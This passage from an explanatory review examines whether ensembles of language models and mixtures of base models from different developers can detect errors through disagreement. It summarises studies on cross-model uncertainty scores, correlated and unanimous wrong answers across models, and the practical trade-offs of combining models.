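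Kim and colleagues also tried an approach that needs less compute, in which the members share pretraining but then train for a long time on new text. They started from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and trained copies on repeated passes through 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 35.8% for one copy, 38.8% for an ensemble of two and 40.6% for an ensemble of eight. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, with the settings from earlier work, reached 39.2%. Members from one checkpoint can therefore still differ enough to improve predictions, but the experiment did not test how much more an ensemble would gain from separately pretrained members.

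### Better predictions or better warnings?

A single model can keep much of an ensemble's predictive advantage. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and needed an eighth of the compute to run. A developer who only wants better predictions could therefore discard the ensemble after training the new model, but one who wants to detect errors by comparing members would have to keep it.

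For error detection, an ensemble might be worth the compute even when a larger model predicts better. Suppose an ensemble gets 12 of 100 questions wrong, a larger model gets 10 wrong, and a person has time to check ten answers. If the ten answers the ensemble's members disagree on most include six of its errors, and the ten answers the larger model is least certain about include three of its errors, then correcting those errors leaves six with the ensemble and seven with the larger model.

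But the ensemble starts at a disadvantage. If its pooled loss is higher than the larger model's loss, the invisible part of its error alone exceeds the larger model's entire reducible loss. Disagreement must then be a good enough signal of mistakes to make up for the ensemble making more of them.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide some evidence that disagreement between members predicts their errors better than a member's own uncertainty does. Each ensemble they tested had three members pretrained with different seeds. They measured how well each of the two scores predicted the members' average error at individual points in a text, again using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean across those points.

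| Largest models tested in each family | R² using spread | R² using one member's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.351 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide, 598 million | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.347 | 0.116 |

In the byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size, so the advantage of spread is not universal.

The spread also predicts the members' average error partly by construction, because that error includes the spread. A confident error shared by all members adds to the pooled prediction's error but not to the spread. Testing whether spread predicts the pooled prediction's error would show more directly whether disagreement indicates mistakes that averaging fails to correct. The comparison also gives the single model only one member's share of the compute. A larger model trained with the whole budget would make fewer errors, and its entropy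 might be more informative.

### Existing models that allow a test

Researchers can compare pretrain and finetune ensembles without pretraining new models, because several public families include repeated runs with different seeds. The table lists the runs that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used from three families, and the T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues released.

| Family | Parameters per model | Runs at each size | Training text |
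|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 410 million | 6 to 10 | The Pile, a collection from 22 sources |
| DataDecide | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 3 | C4, which is cleaned web text, or Dolma, which adds books and code |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 | Web text, code and mathematics |
| T5 | 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion | 5 | C4 |

The Pythia counts exclude runs with unusually high loss, which could otherwise produce disagreement simply because one member is bad.

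A researcher could take three Delphi runs of one size and fine-tune each with three seeds on the same question-answering data, producing nine models. The three models from one run form a finetune ensemble, and one model from each run together form a pretrain ensemble. Averaged over all combinations, the two kinds of ensemble have equally accurate members because they contain the same nine models. The researcher could then count how often all three members give the same wrong answer with high confidence. If this happened less often in the pretrain ensembles, the difference would measure what separate pretraining adds.

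Three runs is a small sample, so repeating the comparison at several model sizes would help. The T5 models provide five runs, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

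## Does mixing different base models expose shared mistakes?

Ensemble members pretrained with different seeds still share an architecture and usually learn from the same text. Base models from different developers can differ in both, and users can combine them without training anything because many developers release their models' weights. Such mixtures expose some confident mistakes that repeated sampling from one model misses. But different models also give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance, and it is hard to predict which mistakes a model shares from who developed it.

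### Comparing answers within and between models

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for free-text answers. The score requires only the text of the answers, so it also works with commercial models whose weights and probabilities are secret.

The user samples several answers to a question from the model being checked, and several more from other models. An embedding model then converts each answer into a vector, such that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. Let $S_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity between the checked model's own answers, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. The scores are

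$$\text{AU} = 1 - S_{\text{self}}, \qquad \text{EU} = S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU} = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}$$

AU is the usual self-consistency score, which is high when a model's answers to the same question disagree. Hamidieh and colleagues call it aleatoric uncertainty, although the answers can also disagree because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. EU, their epistemic term, is high when the model's answers are more similar to each other than to the other models' answers. In the total, TU, the self-similarity cancels, leaving the average distance between the model's answers and the other models' answers.

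Suppose a user asks five models for the capital of Australia several times, and each model always repeats its own answer. Two answers have similarity 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise, and we compare each model with the other four. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is zero for every model, so a self-consistency check would not flag a wrong answer, and total uncertainty (TU) equals epistemic uncertainty (EU).

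| Answers of the five models | TU of a model that answers Sydney | TU of a model that answers Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Sydney, 4 Canberra | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 Sydney, 2 Canberra, 1 Melbourne | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 Sydney, 2 Canberra | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 Sydney | 0 | – |

The score works well when only one model is wrong. When most models share the mistake, the correct models look less reliable than the wrong ones. When all five share it, the score gives no warning.

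### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The ten tasks included question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation, with 100 questions or texts each. To compare AU and TU fairly, they used ten answers for each measure: ten by one model for AU, and two by each of the five models for TU. A larger Llama model marked the answers against reference answers. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on six of the tasks.

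| Task | Self-consistency (AU) | Total (TU) | Wrong answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 29–42 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 3–7 |
| WMT16 (German to English) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 3–9 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 35–50 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 31–65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 20–35 |

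The three largest gains were on HotpotQA, CoQA and translation, but the models made so few mistakes on CoQA and translation that those two results are fragile. The HotpotQA result is stronger evidence. If each model declined to answer the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy on the rest averaged 69.2% with TU and 66.2% with AU.

EU helped most where a model's answers were consistent. Among the third of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had higher EU than right ones, and the difference remained significant among the most consistent 5%. Disagreement between models therefore helps identify errors that can't be detected from one model's consistency alone. EU separated right answers from wrong ones less well when AU was high.

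Extra samples from one model did not make up for the lack of other models. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because in the main results TU reached only 0.82 on the same task with twice as many answers.

Hamidieh and colleagues also replaced the other models with noisy copies of the model being checked. The copies sometimes improved on AU, but overall they helped less than different base models did. This test directly compared mixing base models with perturbing one checkpoint, but it did not include fine-tuned or separately pretrained members.

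The score suits questions with one correct answer that models phrase in similar ways. Across the tasks, EU detected errors better when the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72). When different models succeed on different questions, one model is often right while several others are wrong. The score also suits summaries less well, because two good summaries can differ in content.

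Programming errors also vary between models. In one example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that worked in different ways but all left the final element out of a count. The paper reports that different models typically do not share such repeated errors, so comparing their programs can expose a mistake that one model makes consistently.

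### How often do different models choose the same wrong answer?

The evidence from multiple-choice tests is less favourable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and HuggingFace (349 models). On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

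Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 75% of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the last. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they will still pick the same option 59.5% of the time. The Helm average alone therefore doesn't show that the models share anything beyond a tendency to pick tempting options, though a shared wrong answer gives the user no warning whatever its cause.

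Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even stronger agreement among newer models. They gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, because agreement on those is automatic.

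A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. But the average model scored only 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so it did correct many individual errors. It fell short of the best model partly because it counted the answers of much weaker models equally.

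They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers. That inference is weak, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Counting unanimous errors is the most direct way to measure the mistakes that disagreement between models can't reveal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 questions, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In many of the unanimous errors, the models reported a contradiction where there was none.

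### Estimates that cannot be right by luck

Questions with numerical answers avoid tempting options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and measured each error in powers of ten.

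They split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varies between answers. The average error accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model, so asking the same model again changed little. The table shows the effective number of members, calculated with the formula, for these answers and for two panels of language-model judges, one of them from *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online shopping.

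| Answers combined | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Fermi estimates from one model | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 30 Fermi estimates from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| 21 judges of product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The increase from 1.10 to 1.65 comes with a much larger increase in disagreement. If all errors have the same variance σ², the difference between two answers has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), so lowering r from 0.906 to 0.591 makes that variance more than four times as large. Answers from two different models therefore disagree much more than two answers from one model, even though most of their error is still shared.

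All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate those above a billion. But this shared trend explained only about 17% of the error variance between questions, and most of the correlation between models remained after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it.

### Does it help to choose different developers?

The leaderboard results suggest that mixing base models helps somewhat. On HuggingFace, two models from the same company agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their joint errors, other things being equal, and models with the same base architecture agreed on 7.6 points more. On Helm, the effect of a shared company was only 2.2 points.

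Accuracy often affected shared errors more than whether the models came from the same company. On Helm, if two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted effects add up to 13.5 points more agreement on errors. Two accurate models from competing companies can therefore share more mistakes than two less accurate models from one company.

Some pairs are almost the same model. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, because the vision model builds on the text-only one. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A user can detect such pairs by comparing their wrong answers, but not always from their names.

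Other studies disagree about how much the model family matters. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, though some of the judges in a family apparently differed only in their prompts. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that family made almost no difference. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.833 within a family and 0.825 across families. It was slightly higher for models of the same generation (0.871) than for other pairs (0.824).

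*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge with 27 billion parameters made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. The largest gain from replacing a judge, 10.0 points, came when the replacement's errors were least like the original judge's. The gain was 3.0 points when their errors were most alike, but the experiment compared only six arrangements.

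Hossain and colleagues found that two Qwen judges fine-tuned from one checkpoint by reinforcement learning with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. At these correlations, five judges from one checkpoint would count as about 2.0 independent ones, and five different models as about 2.6. This rough comparison uses only one pair of seeds, so it shows only that mixing base models may give a moderate improvement.

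### Why would unrelated models err together?

The most obvious reason different base models share mistakes is that their training text overlaps. Large pretraining datasets contain many factual errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models can reproduce them. Different companies collect much of the same public web, so a false claim that appears on many websites can reach all their models.

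Developers also often train new models on text generated by existing ones, and *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reviews evidence that the new models inherit and amplify the existing models' biases. If two companies train on text from the same model, their own models can share its mistakes even without common weights. Using text from several models may not solve the problem, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

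Flawed tests can make models look more alike than they are. The hardest questions in the Colombian law benchmark included some about a document the models did not receive, and one about a court ruling from after their training data ended. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Failing these questions is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the law.

Errors in the answer key also make models appear to share mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models agreed but differed from the official answer by a factor of about 30 or more. They found 29, or 5.5% of the total. Four of these had an answer that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 reduced the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong official answers were not the main cause. The search would miss a wrong official answer if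 it was close to the models' estimates or if the models disagreed on the question.

None of these studies measured how much each cause contributes, so it is unclear how much different training text would help.

### Weak models and hard questions

A mixture can look diverse because one of its models is worse than the rest. Suppose a strong model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a second model repeats five of these errors and answers the other five questions correctly. The table compares the cases where the second model makes 10 or 30 errors in total.

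| | Equally accurate second model | Weaker second model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the second model | 10 | 30 |
| Questions on which the two disagree | 10 | 30 |
| Strong model's errors among them | 5 | 5 |
| Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.15 |

The weaker model looks more independent by the usual measure, but it exposes the same five errors and raises five times as many false alarms.

Hamidieh and colleagues' results show this problem. They weighted all the models equally because the models perform similarly overall, but accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 35% to 69%. For Llama, the most accurate model on that task, adding cross-model disagreement lowered the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. Disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.346, so the other models tended to disagree with Llama more when it was right than when it was wrong.

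Differences in question difficulty distort the correlation in the other direction. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model independently misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.27 because all the models fail more often on hard questions. But five such models all miss a hard question only 8% of the time, so they usually disagree on it and the user gets a warning.

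*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that, on real data, the estimated correlations between language models shrank considerably when its statistical model allowed for the difficulty of each question. Some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Much of the apparent similarity between models may therefore come from the difficulty of the questions. Unanimous mistakes can still be harmful, however, because a question can be "difficult" because every model has learned the same false answer.

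Chance can also make forecasting errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Three models that each gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistake.

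### Which mixtures are worth using?

The evidence favours combining a few models of similar accuracy that have made different mistakes on questions like those the user will ask. On a set of questions with known answers, counting how often all the models give the same wrong answer is more informative than an average correlation, which also reflects how hard the questions are and how much the models differ in ability. If several models have a common origin, including one of them is usually enough. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the same family. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority vote was wrong, which the paper attributes to correlated errors within that family.

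The members' accuracy matters most for improving the answers themselves. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams each made from only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than a team made only from the most accurate model. Across mixtures of five models, the members' average error had a correlation of 0.98 with the team's error, while the correlation between members' errors did little to predict it. In *Hidden Clones*, a vote of all 17 models was right on 86.70% of questions, barely more than the best model's 86.29%.

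A mixture of models can still help detect errors when it does not improve the answers. The user can keep the best model's answer and consult the others only to decide whether a person should check it. Hamidieh and colleagues found that adding one model improved error detection for Mistral-7B, and that adding a third model usually gave the largest further gain. On TriviaQA, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters also helped detect errors by the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Given the results for Llama on GSM8K, users whose models differ in ability should test this on their own task.

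The models should answer before they see one another's responses. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let five copies of one model discuss their estimates, the typical spread within a team fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared hardly changed. Discussion would therefore remove most of the disagreement that could alert a user to the mistake, without correcting it. The study's results for discussions between different models were inconclusive because of a software fault.

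Mixing models adds a modest amount of computing time if the total number of answers stays the same. On a single graphics processor, Hamidieh and colleagues needed 392 seconds to generate two answers per question from each of five models, compared with 244 seconds for ten answers from one model. Most of the extra time went into loading the models. With five processors working in parallel, the mixture took about 78 seconds, but each processor had to hold its own model.
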